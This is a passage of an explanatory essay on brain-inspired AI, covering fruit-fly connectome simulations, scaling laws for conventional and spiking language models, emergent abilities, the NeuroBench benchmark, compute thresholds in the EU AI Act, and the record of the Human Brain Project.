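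Zador and colleagues dismiss longer contexts and document retrieval as "workarounds for an architectural gap". They may be right about the architecture, but here better context management raised a model's score from about two-thirds to nearly full marks.

Lifelong learning is a clearer gap. Language models' weights stay frozen during use. Fellous and colleagues point out that attempts to keep the models learning tend to damage what they learned before. A model that masters a new game in one session therefore starts the next with the same weights it had before playing, although its developers can save its notes.

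AI also still lags in physical skill, which these test scores don't measure. Zador and colleagues observe that AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table. The failures of conventional models in NeuroVLA's collision tests support this observation. But the fix in those tests was probably faster force readings, which engineers can add without learning anything new about brains.

### Whether the abilities come from principles

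If the brain's abilities depend on a mass of biological detail, there may be no short list of principles to extract. Single neurons offer evidence both for and against this dependence on detail. According to Patel and colleagues, some of whom work for Cortical Labs, a company that works with living neurons, researchers needed an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to reproduce the input and output of one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex. Such a network is far more complex than the weighted sum in a standard artificial neuron. But when the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough. These receptors let more current through when a chemical signal arrives while the membrane is already active, so they amplify inputs that arrive together. Most of the extra complexity thus came from one mechanism that can be described in a sentence.

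Knowing a principle in outline doesn't mean anyone can use it. Zador and colleagues recommend the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the hippocampus quickly stores single episodes and the neocortex slowly extracts what they have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays episodes to the neocortex, so new memories don't overwrite old ones. Psychologists and neuroscientists set out this theory in 1995, but three decades later the workshop still listed lifelong learning as unsolved, so either the theory leaves out something essential or nobody has yet engineered it well.

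### Three ideas shared by neuroscience and AI

Zador and colleagues argue that the major leaps in AI all came from specific findings in neuroscience. The history of three well-known techniques supports that claim unevenly.

Convolutional networks are a clear case of neuroscience leading AI. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one position, and others that respond to the same edge across a range of positions. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modeled on these two kinds of cells, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation.

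The engineers also departed from biology by reusing the same weights across the whole image. The cortex can't do this, since each cell has its own synapses. Applying one 3-by-3 edge detector everywhere takes nine weights, while connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 100 million. The biological idea also took about 50 years to produce strong results, because the large datasets and fast GPUs behind AlexNet's success in 2012 didn't exist before.

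With reward-prediction error, the mathematics came first. A program estimates the value V of each situation, meaning the reward it expects from there on. After each step it computes

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward it has just received and γ discounts later rewards. The program then raises V(now) if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative. Suppose a light always precedes a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the juice is a surprise, so δ is 1 when it arrives. After training, δ is 1 when the light comes on unexpectedly and 0 when the juice follows. If the juice fails to arrive, δ is −1.

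Richard Sutton published this method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988, after earlier work with Andrew Barto. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired in the same pattern, and theorists recognised the match. A theory from AI had therefore explained activity in the brain. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that Sutton and Barto worked independently, which weakens their claim that each advance came from a finding in neuroscience. Experiments on animal learning did influence the method, but they studied behaviour rather than neurons.

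Neuroscience contributed less to experience replay, where it mainly gave engineers a justification for a method they already had. In experience replay, a program stores each situation, its action, the reward and the next situation, then trains on these records again later. Long-Ji Lin described the technique in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that fired together during exploration tended to do so again in sleep. DeepMind made experience replay famous with a program that learned Atari games, and called the technique biologically inspired. Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, had studied the hippocampus, so the analogy may have encouraged the team. But the program drew its records at random, because consecutive moments in a game are too alike to make good training data, whereas hippocampal replay often preserves the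 order of events.

Of the three, only convolutional networks began with a discovery about neurons, and a rough description of the visual cortex was enough to design them without a wiring diagram.

### How fast the maps are arriving

Neuroscience is collecting data faster. For decades, the only animal with a complete connectome was a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024, researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) then added the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. The paper appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Bates and colleagues report about 10⁸ synapses in the fly, compared with 10³ to 10⁴ in the worms and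 sea squirts that researchers had already mapped completely.

Zador and colleagues expect a "coarse-grained" neuromorphic copy of a mouse brain to be feasible within five years, a primate's within ten and a working copy of a human brain within twenty. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly's. A "coarse-grained" copy could omit individual synapses, so the five-year goal could be met without a complete map of the mouse brain. Even a complete map would not by itself reveal the principles by which a brain works. The fly's brain, which has been mapped almost completely, offers the best test so far of what such a map provides.

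### The fly brain on Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the whole fly-brain map on Intel's neuromorphic chip. Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 7 millivolts above rest. The strength of a connection is 0.275 millivolts of input for each synapse between the two neurons, and the sending neuron's chemistry determines whether it excites or inhibits. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must deliver a spike at once to make a resting neuron fire.

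Merging the synapses between each pair of neurons reduced 50 million synapses to 15 million connections. The map was still hard to fit because each of the chip's cores has only 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses, and although most neurons have a modest number of inputs, one has 10,356. Many inputs to a neuron have the same weight and delay, so the team stored them as one shared entry in memory. No neuron then needed more than 165 entries, and the full map fitted on 12 chips. This method works only if the weights stay fixed, which rules out learning.

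The team tested the system by stimulating about 20 neurons that sense sugar. Loihi 2 simulated one second of activity in 54 milliseconds, 82 times faster than Brian 2, a standard simulation program. Longer time steps raised the advantage to about 350 times. But only about 0.3% of the neurons were active in this test. When the team made every neuron fire 40 times a second, the advantage with the original time steps fell to 2.4 times, and the chip ran slower than a real brain. The comparison covers speed but not energy use, and it doesn't include a GPU.

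Most neurons fired at nearly the same rates as in Brian 2. The team traced the exceptions to two compromises: a cap on about 1,100 very strong connections and a slower route for the sugar signal. They reproduced the differences in software. The chip therefore ran the model almost faithfully. But Brian 2 runs the same simplified model, so the match can't show whether a real fly's brain works this way.

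### Giving the map a body

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks to food, grooms itself and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. The company's more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that the developers picked a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and manually set how strongly each would affect movement. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then moved the legs. Visual signals entered the brain model but had little influence on behaviour, and the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Eon Systems acknowledges that the demonstration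 doesn't prove structure alone is sufficient.

Two weeks later, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how misleading a lifelike body can be. They took a network based on a worm's connectome and trained a second network to translate its activity into movements of a fly's body. The body walked, although worms have no legs. "We need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work," Brunton told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a trained program sits between the brain model and the body, the behaviour may come from that program rather than from the brain model.

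In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did not train the network. They ran 172,433 simulated neurons with settings from an earlier model and connected them to a fly's body through fixed rules. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. When the team randomly rewired the network while keeping the number and type of each neuron's connections, the fly reached only 18%.

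However, one of the hand-written rules told the fly which way to turn. In outline,

turn ∝ valence × (odour on the left − odour on the right)

The valence is the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance in the mushroom body, a part of the brain. The steering came from the rule rather than the wiring, which supplied only the valence.

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment to separate their effects. The table gives the average number of odour sources reached, out of 32.

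| Network | Minnick and colleagues | Rebuilt version | Rebuilt version, valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Rewired | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |

With the valence fixed, a scrambled brain navigated as well as an intact one. Without the odour rule, even the intact fly found an average of 1.9 sources, no more than by wandering at random. The rebuilt fly scored well below the original, so it isn't an exact copy. But Minnick and colleagues found the same thing in a smaller arena, where fixing the valence restored navigation after they had disabled the mushroom body. They acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

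They also made the fly learn to avoid an odour by weakening certain synapses during each simulated punishment. None of the 20 trained flies reached the odour's source. But at first the flies learned to avoid the odour even when they were punished without it, because two-thirds of the neurons that should identify odours were firing all the time. The learning became specific only after the team reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its strength. In real flies, these connections work largely through direct electrical contacts, which the map omits.

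### What the wiring supplies

Some functions did come from the wiring map. Muñoz Arias simulated one female and one male fly connectome, each with about 160,000 neurons. In both, sugar on the mouthparts activated the neuron that extends the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), and the legs resisted a push. In the male, an approaching object triggered a signal for take-off. The leg reflex survived 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles, including replacing them with geared motors. This is good evidence that a biological circuit can control engineered parts.

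Neither connectome could make a body stand, coordinate its six legs or keep it upright in flight. An engineered controller handled walking and a trained one handled flight, both on commands from the connectome. Even the rhythm within a single leg hardly ever appeared with spiking neurons. It became reliable only when Muñoz Arias replaced their spikes with smoothly varying firing rates.

Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, and seven behaved as expected without adjustment. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input. The signal that makes a fly jump did not reach its muscle neuron until the team added an electrical connection by hand.

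These experiments also suggest how much detail a designer would have to copy. The sugar response persisted when Muñoz Arias shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, but almost disappeared when the shuffling mixed types or changed the synapse counts. A plan of which neuron types connect, and how strongly, may therefore be enough for some functions, and would be much simpler than a full connectome.

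Training can supply information missing from the wiring map. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the fly's wiring fixed and let a program learn the properties of each neuron and how to feed in sensory signals and read out movements. The trained model could walk, turn and fly. In the hardest turning test, its average error in direction was 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a rewired network and 13.9 for an ordinary network with more trainable weights. It also learned from fewer examples.

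This is the best evidence here that biological wiring can help a machine learn, but the advantage may not carry over to other problems. The fly's wiring evolved to control a fly's body, the only kind of body tested. The fixed connections also add computation that a count of trainable weights leaves out. And the model first learned by imitating an ordinary neural network that could already walk and fly, so the biological design improved on a conventional solution that had to be found first.

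### Whether the brain offers a quicker route

Any method drawn from the brain has to overtake conventional methods that are improving quickly, at least in software. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are done on computers, so the results show little about robots.

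AI could also help neuroscience catch up. Jin and colleagues note that software that traces neurons and detects synapses in microscope images made the fly-brain map possible. Other software predicts which chemical each neuron releases, and hence whether it excites or inhibits other cells. Both kinds of software speed up the work but make errors. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, the software predicted the wrong chemical for a neuron that normally keeps odour signals sparse, so in their model it excited cells that it should inhibit. For one type of neuron, automatic detection also found only about a fifth as many output synapses as an earlier map showed.

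The same tools also speed up conventional AI research, perhaps more than they speed up neuroscience. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged that May. This is the company's own figure, and more code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. But an AI system can propose a change to another model, test it and measure the result entirely on computers, while a neuroscientist still has to prepare tissue, run microscopes and wait for animals to learn.

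AI may help neuroscience most by translating its findings into practical use. Zador and colleagues complain that useful findings lie unused for years because the people who could build on them don't understand their significance. A system that could read the neuroscience literature and test ideas from it in code might shorten that delay. It would help much less where nobody has made the necessary measurements, such as the actual strength of each synapse in a living fly.

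## Why capabilities are hard to forecast before a system is built

When people call brain-inspired AI unpredictable, they may mean any of four things:

- Nobody can say how capable a planned system will be.
- Nobody knows everything a finished system can do, since tests cover only some situations.
- A system that keeps learning may change in use.
- People may use a system for purposes its makers never considered.

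Engineers can test a finished system, but to forecast a planned one they have to extrapolate from smaller or older systems, assuming that some pattern connects these to the new one. Developers of conventional AI have found a fairly good pattern for one quantity, a model's error in predicting text. The pattern is much less reliable for the abilities people care about, so conventional AI sets a lower standard of predictability for brain-inspired systems than one might expect.

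### How developers forecast a conventional model

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss on a text, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. At a loss of 3 nats, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5%, and at 2 nats about 14%.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small models, that predicts the loss of a larger one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

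L(C) = L∞ + A C^(−α)

C can stand for the model's size, its data or the computation used to train it, which developers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). L∞ is a floor that the loss never gets below, and A and α come from the fit. Suppose the floor is 1.5 nats, α is 0.07, and a small model reached a loss of 3.0 with 10²⁰ FLOP. Ten times the computation multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.07), or 0.85, so the forecast is 1.5 + 1.28 = 2.78. A hundred times the computation gives 2.59. Halving the part above the floor would take about 20,000 times the computation.

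*Meta Models* (2026) describes a test of such forecasts on a large public training run by the Marin project. Marin's own scaling law, fitted to four smaller runs, missed 14 later measurements of the loss by an average of 0.058. A forecasting program that also used the first 4% of the large run missed by an average of 0.022. Both errors are small next to a loss of about 2.25. But the run crashed when it was less than 15% complete, so the forecasts of its final loss remain untested.

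The small models used to forecast a larger one have to be well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to transformers with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on one with 268 million. When the team tried only four combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations a law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. The smallest models were also the hardest to tune. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28% at 134 million.

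This matters for new kinds of network because their inventors tend to test them at small sizes first. A promising design can look hopeless only because nobody tuned it thoroughly.

Even for transformers, the two most influential scaling laws contradicted each other. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a model's size should grow much faster than its training data, but in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Between those two papers, developers trained several large models on too little text.

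People outside the AI companies often can't use these laws. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training computation for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including all those from 2026.

### From lower loss to particular skills

People use language models to perform tasks, and a model's loss doesn't always predict how well it will do them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed loss closely enough to extrapolate on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful.

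The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one team's results but followed a regular trend in another's. The two teams used somewhat different models and different numbers of answer choices.

More encouraging evidence appears in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which cites a correlation of about −0.95 between loss per character and test scores across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. A correlation this strong among models of very different quality can still leave a large error on one task, so it doesn't contradict the 39%.

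In their later paper, Lourie and colleagues rely on a more useful finding, which Mayilvahanan and others published in 2025. Models trained on the same data to the same loss had the same abilities, even when their sizes and architectures differed. If this also holds for spiking networks, a developer could forecast the loss of a planned network, find a conventional model with that loss and test that model instead. The method fails in the case that worries people most, a system better than every existing model.

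### The dispute over emergent abilities

If an ability appears suddenly as models grow, tests of small models don't show that it is coming. According to *Emergence* (2025), Jason Wei and colleagues made this idea precise in 2022 by calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on a test of such an ability stay at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then climb well above that level.

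Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were artifacts of how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right 50% of the time, it passes about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). At 80% per token it passes 11% of the time, at 90% it passes 35%, and at 97% it passes 74%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden jump in the test score.

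The argument doesn't explain every jump in performance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which performance began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level, whichever kind of score they used.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines their initial weights and the order of their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump in performance even though the chance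 of success had changed only slightly.

The two groups remained when the team replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure. The team also reset part of the language model Qwen2.5 in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the retraining data, the copies with half a billion weights split into two groups again, while those with 1.5 billion all did about as well as guessing or better. Much of this difference came from whether a copy had learned the modest skill of answering in the multiple-choice format.

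*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same randomness in complete language models. The study used Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. One test was whether a model could continue a repeated sequence. All the models of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. The ability appeared at a different point in each run, on average earlier in larger models.

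They also found what caused the jump. Just before it, certain parts of the model spread their attention almost evenly over the text, and just after it, those parts attended to the tokens that mattered. When the team copied the later attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint, most of the ability appeared immediately, which showed that the model had changed regardless of how the ability was scored.

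*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) goes further and claims to predict when an ability will arrive in each run. Its forecasting rule, fixed in advance, gave correct time ranges for all ten runs of a kind of model that wasn't used to develop it. But ten runs is a small sample, and a rule that was wrong one time in five would still get all ten right about 11% of the time. The forecasts are also made during training, so they can't help anyone decide whether to start a run.

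By 2026, researchers had good evidence that some jumps in capability come from how tests are scored and others from abrupt learning. The probability of abrupt learning may still change smoothly with model size, but the evidence for this comes from small or partly reset models, because training a leading model a hundred times is too expensive. A developer who trains a leading model once gets whichever outcome the random seed produces.

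### A scaling law for spiking language models

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) applies the claim that loss is predictable only to models within one family of architectures. A scaling law fitted to transformers therefore doesn't predict how a spiking network will improve, and until recently nobody had fitted one to spiking language models trained from scratch.

Researchers have compared spiking language models at a few sizes. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) describes one whose average score on question-answering tests rose only from 29.4% to 29.8% when its size grew from 0.4 to 1.0 billion weights. Training the larger model on five times as much text helped far more. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a model trained on too little text gains little from extra weights. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike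 per Neuron*, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026) reached 1.5 billion weights but still found a clear gap in predicting text.

Saunders, Ren and He (2026) published what they believe is the first proper scaling law for spiking language models, in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*. They trained 19 models with 58 million to 1 billion weights, using four compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and found the model size that gave the lowest loss for each budget. Extrapolating to 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast a loss of 2.74 nats. They then trained a model with 2.4 billion weights to check the forecast, and it reached 2.76 nats.

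That is a good forecast, and it shows that spiking doesn't by itself make a network's loss unpredictable. The best split of computation between model size and training data was also close to the one Hoffmann found for transformers.

The team trained two conventional designs for comparison, a transformer and RWKV. RWKV carries a fixed-size state from token to token, and the spiking models are also built on it. The table gives the lowest loss for each at the smallest and largest of the four budgets.

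| Training computation | Transformer | Conventional RWKV | Spiking RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.20 | 3.36 | 3.70 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.67 | 2.84 | 3.06 |

Adding spikes to RWKV raised its loss by 0.34 nats at the smallest compute budget and 0.23 at the largest. It is unclear whether this supports Kudithipudi and colleagues' suggestion that sparsity could make neuromorphic models improve faster with scale, because Saunders and colleagues list two different losses for the spiking model at each of the two middle budgets. With one set of figures, the gap between the spiking and non-spiking models shrinks at every step, but with the other it is as small at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP as at 10¹⁹, so it may already have stopped shrinking.

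For now, the spiking models need more than ten times as much computation as the transformer to do equally well. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, their loss was 3.06, higher than the transformer's 3.01 with 10¹⁸. The larger spiking run, at 10²⁰ FLOP, still didn't match the transformer at 10¹⁹. The spiking models might use less energy per operation on a suitable chip, but the scaling law doesn't cover energy. Their neurons also fired more often as training went on, approaching 36% of the time, which would reduce any energy saving.

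The largest run used 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which regulators start to worry. The team trained its models with surrogate gradients, a variant of backpropagation, so a system that learns in a new way would need its own scaling law.

### When the learning rule changes

In *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022), Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues measured how much the learning rule can matter by training transformers with 57 to 509 million weights using direct feedback alignment. This method sends the output error straight to each layer through fixed random connections, as e-prop can. It needs about a third less computation than backpropagation because it skips most of the backward pass.

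The saving was never worth the lower accuracy. The team fitted laws with no lower limit on the loss, making it proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation. They found an α of 0.071 for backpropagation and 0.040 for direct feedback alignment. Ten times the computation therefore reduces the loss to 85% of its earlier value with backpropagation, but only to 91% with direct feedback alignment. Direct feedback alignment needs about 60 times the computation to match the reduction that backpropagation achieves with 10 times.

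A forecast that assumed both methods improve at the same rate would have become less accurate with every increase in model size. The same assumption could also lead forecasters to underestimate a new learning rule, if researchers found one with a larger exponent than backpropagation's. Small models would show little of its advantage, since two curves with different slopes can start close together.

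No strictly local learning rule has yet been shown to scale as well as backpropagation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) surveys the largest results for each family of learning rules and finds that strictly local ones remain much less scalable. A rule modelled on the branches of neurons has trained networks that compete with backpropagation on small image datasets, but no one has reported results for it on the full ImageNet dataset or on a GPT-style language model. The spiking network QKFormer reaches 85.65% accuracy on ImageNet, but its developers trained it using backpropagation with surrogate gradients, not a local rule.

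### What NeuroBench measures

Forecasters also need tests that work for both spiking and conventional systems. *NeuroBench* is the most serious attempt to provide them, a benchmark that Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2023) designed with about a hundred researchers from universities and companies. It accepts any kind of network, which avoids arguments about what counts as neuromorphic.

One part of NeuroBench compares algorithms regardless of the chip they run on. It measures how well a network does its task, how much memory it needs, how many of its connections and activations are zero, and how many synaptic operations it performs, counting multiply-adds separately from plain additions. Version 1.0 has four tasks: learning new spoken keywords from five examples each, detecting road users with an event camera, predicting a monkey's finger movements from its brain activity, and continuing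 a chaotic series of numbers.

The early results show why networks should be compared on the same unit of work. On the keyword task, the spiking network performed 365,000 additions each time it ran, while the conventional one performed 7.85 million multiply-adds. But the spiking network ran 200 times for each one-second recording and the conventional network ran once, so the spiking network performed 73 million operations per recording, about nine times as many. It was also less accurate, averaging 75% over the sessions against 89%. Spikes clearly helped on the monkey data. For one animal, both networks predicted movements equally well and ran equally often, but the spiking network used 276 additions per run and the conventional one used 3,836 multiply-adds.

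These counts leave out neuron updates. The spiking network for the monkey data has 52 neurons, and *GC-LIF* counts two operations per neuron, so the updates would add about 100 operations to the 276. The counts also leave out data preparation and apply only to digital networks that run in time steps, which excludes analogue designs.

The other part of NeuroBench measures real machines, including their speed, their energy use and the resources needed to prepare the data. Its first two tasks are recognizing a place from its sounds and solving a type of optimization problem. Yik and colleagues mention closed-loop tasks for robots only as a possible extension.

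For forecasting, NeuroBench's most important omission is training. Its algorithm measures describe how a finished network runs, not how much compute was used to train it, so they don't supply the C in a scaling law. The baselines are also single networks of a convenient size. A developer can use NeuroBench to compare two finished designs, but not to predict how either would perform with a thousand times the resources.

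### Comparing the brain with a computation threshold

The missing unit matters in practice because some laws rely on one. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

For a rough comparison with a person, the human brain has an estimated 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives one spike per second, the brain handles about 10²³ to 10²⁴ synaptic events over 30 years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). Another approach starts from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, whose estimates based on the brain's mechanisms range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The last column of the table treats each synaptic event as one FLOP.

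| Assumption | Total over 30 years | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike a second | 9.5 × 10²² events | 1% |
| 10¹⁵ synapses, one spike a second | 9.5 × 10²³ events | 10% |
| Carlsmith's low figure | 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.1% |
| Carlsmith's high figure | 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 950% |

On most of these figures, a machine with a person's learning efficiency could acquire an adult's abilities and remain below the threshold. But small changes in the assumptions change the answer. At Mead's estimate of ten spikes a second, the larger synapse count gives 9.5 × 10²⁴ events, almost exactly the threshold.

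It also depends on how much computation an event represents. On a simple digital chip, an event is one addition, plus several more operations if the synapse learns. Imitating one cortical neuron takes a multilayer network, which suggests that an event in a real neuron may represent far more computation. If each event counted as about 11 FLOP, the larger estimate in the table would reach the threshold.

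The two counts also differ in how they include inactive connections and learning. A synapse that receives no spike adds nothing to the count of events, while a conventional network still multiplies by zeros unless it runs on special hardware. Training a transformer takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token. Filipovich and colleagues explain that only a third of this is used to run the network forwards, and the rest is used to trace the error and update the weights. A brain uses the same spikes to act and to learn, so its training can't be counted separately.

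A threshold in FLOP is a useful warning only while capability rises roughly in step with computation. Regulators might underestimate a system that learned efficiently enough to be highly capable with little computation. Nothing built so far comes close to this, and the spiking models that Saunders and colleagues trained take over ten times the computation for the same result. The comparison with a person also makes the brain look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out evolution. The AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users, but much of that evidence exists only after someone has built the model.

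### Where brain-inspired systems are no harder to forecast

Most of the systems the field produces are easier to forecast than a new kind of learner. A model converted from a conventional one keeps most of its source's abilities, though SpikingBrain2.0 lost more in hard reasoning than in general knowledge. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that conversion takes less training when the new design keeps some of the original kind of attention. A developer who knows the source model and the planned changes can therefore make a reasonable guess at the result.

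If a new chip runs the same network more efficiently, the network's abilities stay nearly the same, as they did when Loihi 2 ran the fly-brain model. The chip's speed and energy use can be hard to predict, but an engineer can build a small system and measure them.

Forecasting is especially hard only for systems that learn by a new principle. They have no source model to test, and the scaling exponents for backpropagation and limits set in FLOP may not apply to them. Researchers could make forecasting easier by training models of several sizes, fitting a scaling law, and checking its forecast on a larger model, as Saunders and colleagues did for surrogate gradients. They would have to tune each size far more thoroughly than usual to give an unfamiliar learning rule a fair chance. Even then, they would be forecasting loss, and particular skills would be as uncertain as they are for transformers.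 A company that found a much better rule might also go straight to a large model without publishing any small ones, leaving others with nothing to extrapolate from.

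## What the Human Brain Project expected and what happened

Without a scaling law, forecasters have to rely on expert judgement. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, left an unusually full record of these judgements. Its founders wrote down what they hoped to achieve, social scientists inside the project studied what its researchers expected, and an outside panel reviewed the results.

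### What the project set out to build

The Human Brain Project won its funding in a contest, which gave applicants a reason to promise a great deal. According to *Neurorobotics* (Röhrbein, 2016), the EU's advisers proposed in 2009 that the EU fund a few very large, high-risk research projects. The call drew 23 proposals, and in January 2013 the European Commission picked two of the six finalists, the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene.

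The proposal's main aim was to build a shared computing infrastructure for brain research. It also aimed "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", as quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a review for the Commission by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024). Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who initiated the project, had gone further in 2009, saying that scientists could build a functional artificial human brain within ten years.

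Markram thought the project could do this without measuring every neuron and synapse. It would pool data from around the world, find the rules by which brains are built, and use them to fill in what nobody could measure. He expected this to work because many of the rules hold across brain areas and species. In September 2015, a Human Brain Project (2015) presentation to its funders still listed a "working simulation of the brain" among the things the project would develop.

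Several of the project's twelve subprojects were meant to build on one another's work in sequence. Experimenters and theorists would supply data and rules, which the simulation team would turn into brain models. The neuromorphic team would run the models on its two machines, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, and the neurorobotics team would connect the models to bodies.

The chain needed special machines because, as Pipa and colleagues explain, a supercomputer typically takes several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed network. At five minutes per second, simulating one day of learning would take 300 days.

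One test of the chain used a model of a small circuit in the cortex, developed at the research centre in Jülich. Several teams competed to run it as fast as the real circuit, some on neuromorphic machines and others on supercomputers or GPUs. SpiNNaker was the first to reach that speed, with fairly old technology, and the other teams later matched it with much newer hardware.

The twelfth subproject dealt with ethics and society. *Beyond Research Ethics*, a paper by some of its members, lists the subproject's four jobs as foresight, philosophical reflection, public engagement, and helping researchers with ethical questions. The Foresight Lab at King's College London did the foresight work until 2020.

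### The open letter of 2014

Many neuroscientists doubted that the plan would work. In July 2014, several hundred of them signed an open letter to the Commission, asking it to review the project's science and management and calling for an independent steering committee. The immediate trigger was a plan to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from the project's core. Later that year, the neuroscientists Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent complained in *Nature* that the project was turning into database management and a hunt for new kinds of computer.

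The dispute was partly about forecasting. Markram planned to build a model of the brain upwards from cells, and expected the brain's abilities to appear once the model had enough detail. His critics thought researchers also had to work downwards from behaviour, because otherwise they wouldn't know which details mattered or how to tell whether the model was right.

A mediation committee of 27 people largely agreed with the critics. In its March 2015 report, the committee told the project to set concrete objectives achievable in the time available, bring cognitive neuroscience back, and describe its aims to the public "clearly and faithfully". The project changed its leadership and accepted the recommendations. *Beyond Research Ethics* describes the project's shift in emphasis from bottom-up brain simulation to building infrastructure for other researchers.

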